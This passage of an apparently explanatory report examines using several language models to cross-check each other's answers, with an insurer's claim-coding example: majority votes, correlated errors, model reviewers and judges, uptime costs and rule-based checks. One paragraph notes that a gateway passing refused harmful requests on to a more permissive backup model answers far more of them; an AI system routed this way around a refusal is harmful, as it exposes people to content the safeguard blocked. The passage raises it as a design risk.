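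The real figures may be slightly worse, because the researchers rechecked the human answer key only where at least four models' answers contradicted it. Any mistake that people and models shared stayed in the key.

When a question has only two possible answers, as the drug question did, any two models that get it wrong give the same answer. The insurer will therefore catch more errors by comparing two models' choices among codes A to D than by asking them whether a claim looks fraudulent.

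*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used DeepSeek and Mistral models to judge separately which papers to include. The process kept 802 papers automatically and sent 303 to a person, mostly because the models disagreed or the case was borderline. The person rejected 223 of the 303. Nobody had to check the 802, but according to the review, agreement between models shows consistency, not accuracy.

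*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that models screening papers agreed with one another on most decisions but were often wrong, so combining them could help only a little. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should check it. Its researchers used models to translate software and found their first silent error by luck. They tried a second model to save money, and its translation behaved differently from one they had already accepted.

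The insurer can also give more weight to the errors that do the most harm. For example, it could refer a claim to the fraud investigators only if both models return D. This would have protected the honest customer with the damaged roof in the correlated example, unless the second model made the same mistake.

### A majority vote of three

The software can settle disagreements between models by vote, without involving staff. It sends the claim to three models and acts on any code that at least two of them return.

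The simplest calculation counts each answer as just right or wrong, so the vote fails whenever two or more models are wrong. If each has an error rate *p* and their errors are independent, the vote's error rate is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If three models are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of claims. If the models instead share half of their errors, all three are wrong on the same 5% of claims, and each is independently wrong on about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The vote is then wrong on all of the shared 5% and about 0.8% of the rest, which is 5.8% of all claims.

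More models would not help much. Five would bring the error rate down to 5.1%, and no number of them could bring it below the 5% that every model gets wrong. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar floor exists for yes-or-no questions under less extreme assumptions. It gives each model a hidden score on each question, drawn from a bell curve, and counts the model as wrong if the score is too low. If the scores of any two models have correlation *ρ* and each model has error rate *e*, the error rate of an ever larger vote approaches:

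Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*ρ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is 3.5%.

The right-or-wrong calculation slightly overstates the error rate for claims with four possible codes, because two wrong models may choose different codes. If all three answers differ, there is no majority, and the insurer can send the claim to staff. If errors are independent and wrong codes are random, about 1.8% of claims would go to staff, and only 1% would automatically get a wrong code.

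### Votes against the best single model

The insurer's three models are equally accurate, but in practice one model is usually better, and the others can outvote it when it is right. If the best model is wrong on 6% of claims, the other two are each wrong on 10%, and all three are wrong together on 5%, the vote is wrong on 5.4%. The insurer would pay for three models and gain only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy over the best one alone.

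Recent tests have given the same result. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) had twelve models answer 3,076 medical questions. *BioEVAL* (2026) used 359 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also tried a vote among its 15 models.

| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | All 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
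| Medicine | All 12 | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Medicine | Best group of 4 | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| Bioengineering | Best group of 5 | 90.0% | 92.5% |

In both cases where the vote won, the researchers picked the group after seeing which combination scored highest on the same questions. Customers have to choose before the claims arrive, so they should expect a smaller gain. On the medical questions, the best group of four cost 3.1 times as much as the best single model and was 1.1 points more accurate. The vote of twelve cost 10.2 times as much and was no better. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. That would save money but miss mistakes the first model makes with confidence.

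Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. Voting beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Many of these groups contained a model much weaker than the best, so a customer who picked three models of similar quality would probably do better than these percentages suggest.

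Kim also gives an exact formula for the vote's gain in accuracy over the best of three models:

*G* = 1 − *B* − 3*D* + 2*F*

*B* is the best model's accuracy, *D* is the share of questions that two of the models both miss, averaged over the three pairs, and *F* is the share that all three miss. For the insurer's equal models with half their errors in common, *B* is 90%, *D* is 5.26% and *F* is 5.01%. The gain is 4.2 points, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%. The insurer can measure all three quantities on its 1,000 past claims before it pays for a vote.

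Choosing models that make different mistakes helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou used their compression measure to pick groups of five models and compared them with equally accurate groups. Majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions in the chosen groups and 12.7 in the others. When four of the five models had to agree, the chosen groups left more questions unanswered but were no more accurate on the ones they answered.

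### Mixing models or repeating one

A customer can also ask the same model several times, because its answers vary at random. This needs only one provider, so a customer would want to know whether using different models catches more errors.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), a well-known argument for mixing models, describes a method in which several models each propose an answer and another model combines the proposals into one. Using only open-weight models, the method outscored GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer.

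Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, then replaced the six different models with six answers from the best one, which raised the score from 59.1 to 65.7. The six models had scored between 25.4 and 53.1 on their own, so mixing them gave the combining model many poor answers. Across tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics, combining several answers from the best model for each task scored 3.8 points higher on average than the mixtures.

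Mixing models did better when they were about equally good. Li and colleagues built one test from three subjects and used a different specialist model for each. The best mixture beat repeated answers from the best all-round model by only 0.35 points. In another experiment, they started with 30 combined answers from one model. Adding answers from an equally accurate second model raised accuracy by about two points, while adding answers from a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5. These were mostly small models from 2024, and the experiments measured the quality of a combined answer, not how many errors a comparison would expose.

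Running the same model again can correct only mistakes that vary between attempts. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had seven models extract data from 18 papers five times each. On average, 76.4% of the items were right every time, 19.2% only sometimes, and 4.4% never. If the insurer's model misreads the roof claim on every attempt, five identical answers will only make D look more certain.

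In a second task, the seven models checked whether ten papers met 23 reporting guidelines. Repeating one model five times matched the human reviewers on 89.2% of items, and a vote of five different models matched them on 93.3%. The 89.2% seems to be an average over models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 91.8% with five attempts, so the gain over a well-chosen single model may be small. The comparison also covered only ten papers.

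The same experiment suggests that disagreement between one model's repeated attempts can warn of a wrong answer. When all five attempts agreed, the answer matched the reviewers' 93.2% of the time. When they split four to one, it matched 65% of the time, and when they split three to two, 55.2%. An insurer with one provider could send split decisions to staff, though it would still miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

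### A second model as reviewer

In the third arrangement, one model codes the claim and a second checks the code against the claim. If the second model reports a mistake, the claim goes to staff or back to the first model for another attempt. This suits long answers, such as letters and programs, because the second model can point to a particular sentence or line.

The result depends on how many wrong answers the reviewer catches and how many right ones it objects to. Suppose it catches 60% of the insurer's wrong codes and objects to 10% of the right ones. It then flags 600 wrong codes and 900 right ones in 10,000 claims. Staff review more claims than under the correlated cross-check, and 400 errors remain instead of 360.

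Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Each contained five planted errors. A review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because using different models helped.

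The size of the advantage is uncertain too, since Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. False alarms were common. Only about 28% of GPT-5.4's objections matched a planted error, though some of the others may have identified real faults that nobody had planted. Some of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, such as claims that a real software feature did not exist.

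A reviewer also tends to approve mistakes that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues measured this on the two leaderboards where they studied error agreement. They chose the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge, used its answers as the answer key, and compared every other model's judged accuracy with its real accuracy. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers wrong wherever they had made a mistake.

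Suppose the insurer uses one model to judge three others, and the judge codes 90% of claims correctly. The error agreement is 0.6. The judge and the model it is judging are both wrong on 8% of claims for the first model, 6% for the second and 3% for the third.

| Other model | Real accuracy | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 82.8% |
| Equal | 90% | 89.6% |
| Stronger | 96% | 90.8% |

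The stronger model makes less than a quarter as many mistakes per correct answer as the weaker one, but the judge scores it only eight points higher. If the weaker model's errors had been independent of the judge's, the judge would have scored the weaker model at about 73%, well below its real accuracy. The mistakes they share are enough on their own to make the judge overestimate that accuracy instead.

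Using another company's judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The insurer should therefore test a reviewer on claims that the primary is known to have miscoded, even if the reviewer comes from a different company.

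A cheaper kind of review doesn't ask the second model to write anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question and the first model's answer, and calculate how improbable it finds each token of that answer. If it gives the *T* tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, its surprise is:

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*)

For a one-letter code, the surprise is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the second model gives that code. If the second model gives D a probability of 5%, the surprise is 20, and the software could send the claim to staff.

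On MMLU questions, the second model's surprise was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. This is a useful improvement for little computing, but the test is far from reliable, and the models were small. The method also needs the second model's probabilities for text it didn't generate, which many commercial APIs don't provide. In longer answers, correct but unusual wording can also cause surprise.

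### What checking does to uptime

Failover needs only one working provider, but a cross-check needs two. If the outages of the insurer's two providers are independent, both are up for 0.995 × 0.9994 of the time, or 99.44%. Suppose a third provider has 99.5% uptime. The three possible rules give the following:

| Rule | Uptime | Minutes down in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two providers is enough | 99.9997% | 0.4 |
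| Both providers must answer | 99.44% | 725 |
| Two of three providers must answer | 99.997% | 4 |

With the same two accounts, the insurer can have 23 seconds of downtime a quarter if it uses the second as a backup, or 12 hours if it uses both for a strict cross-check. The primary alone is down for 10.8 hours. A third provider removes most of the conflict between preventing outages and catching errors, though a fault shared by two of the three would still stop the system.

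The insurer could relax the rule during an outage and act on whichever answer arrives. Of every 10,000 claims, about 56 would go through with only one model's code. Between five and six of those codes would be wrong, and a cross-check would have caught three or four of them. Across all claims, undetected errors would rise from 3.6% to about 3.64%. This is a sensible trade-off for most claims, especially if the software marks the unchecked codes and sends those claims to the second model once it is available again.

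Relying on one model during an outage is less sensible for decisions that are hard to reverse. The insurer could hold large payments and fraud referrals until both models are available and let smaller claims through. Sending every claim to staff instead would be impractical, because about 417 claims would arrive during an hour's outage, and reviewing them would take about 21 hours of work.

Ordinary failover can also defeat a cross-check without any visible error. Suppose the software requests one answer from Claude and one from GPT through the gateway, and Claude is down. If the gateway applies its usual failover rule to the Claude request, GPT answers both. The two codes will nearly always match, the queue for staff will almost empty, and the insurer's results will look unusually good. The software should check which model produced each answer and not count the same model twice. If it uses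 a third provider as a substitute, the rate of disagreement will probably differ.

### Free-text answers

Two codes are easy to compare because they either match or don't. Letters to a customer are harder to compare, because two letters can differ in every sentence and both be correct, or be almost identical except for the amount of money promised.

*From API to Action* shows that exact comparison works poorly for written descriptions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta extracted details from trials of electrical brain stimulation in people with Parkinson's disease. They agreed on more than 99% of yes-or-no items but on only 48.6% of descriptions of where the researchers had applied the current, mostly because they worded the same place differently, not because they made mistakes. A cross-check that required identical text would have sent about half of these descriptions to people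 for review with little reason.

The insurer could use another model to check whether two letters mean the same thing. This handles differences in wording, but the comparing model can make mistakes too, and it can't detect that both letters are wrong. It is more reliable to have each model return the decision, amount, deadline and policy clause in separate fields along with the letter, so that software can compare those fields exactly. The software also has to check that the amount and deadline in the letter match the fields, since a model may write different figures in the two places.

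Refusals are easier to compare than letters. In the earlier example, the primary refuses 95% of harmful requests and the backup refuses 80%. If the chat assistant answers only when neither model refuses, it answers at most 500 of 10,000 harmful requests, or 100 if the two models' refusals are independent. A gateway that passes refused requests on to the backup would answer at least 2,000. However, requiring both models to accept a request also means that a harmless question goes unanswered if either one refuses it.

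### Checks that use no language model

Software can catch some mistakes without a second opinion by looking up or calculating the answer. A rule can reject code A when the policy has expired or the amount exceeds a limit. For the damaged roof, the software could look up the weather at the customer's address on the day of the reported storm. It could then flag a D for review if the records show a severe storm, or an A if they show a calm day. The records could be wrong, but not for the same reason as a language model that misread the customer's description.

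Programs are even easier to check because software can test them automatically. But a program that calculates payments correctly for every tested insurance policy can still get the payment wrong for a policy with an unusual deductible.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared several ways of finding false references in research papers. Looking up each reference's DOI, an identifier for publications, caught only 21.8% of the false ones. GPT-5.1 with access to publication databases caught 96.7% but also flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones. The best results came from a program that applied fixed rules to database records and used a language model only for references the rules couldn't settle. Depending on the model, this combination caught 97% to 99% of false references and flagged about 4% of genuine ones. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat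 its results as an upper limit.

The difference in false alarms matters more when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 references are false. The combination of rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would find 99 of them and raise about 370 false alarms. GPT-5.1 with database access would find 97 and raise more than 4,700. Someone has to check each of those alarms, and people who find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50 may stop looking carefully.

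People also make mistakes. In the study of medical trials, two reviewers had classified each trial and a third had settled their disagreements, but 38 of the 1,020 final answers were still wrong. If the insurer's staff miscode 5% of the 1,040 disputed claims, they add 52 wrong codes to the 360 that the cross-check misses.

The simplest way to protect the customer with the damaged roof is to use one model and have a member of staff read every claim it marks D before the decision takes effect. If the model returns D for 3% of claims, staff would review 300 claims a day, which would take 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the full cross-check. This would not catch claims that the model wrongly approves for payment.
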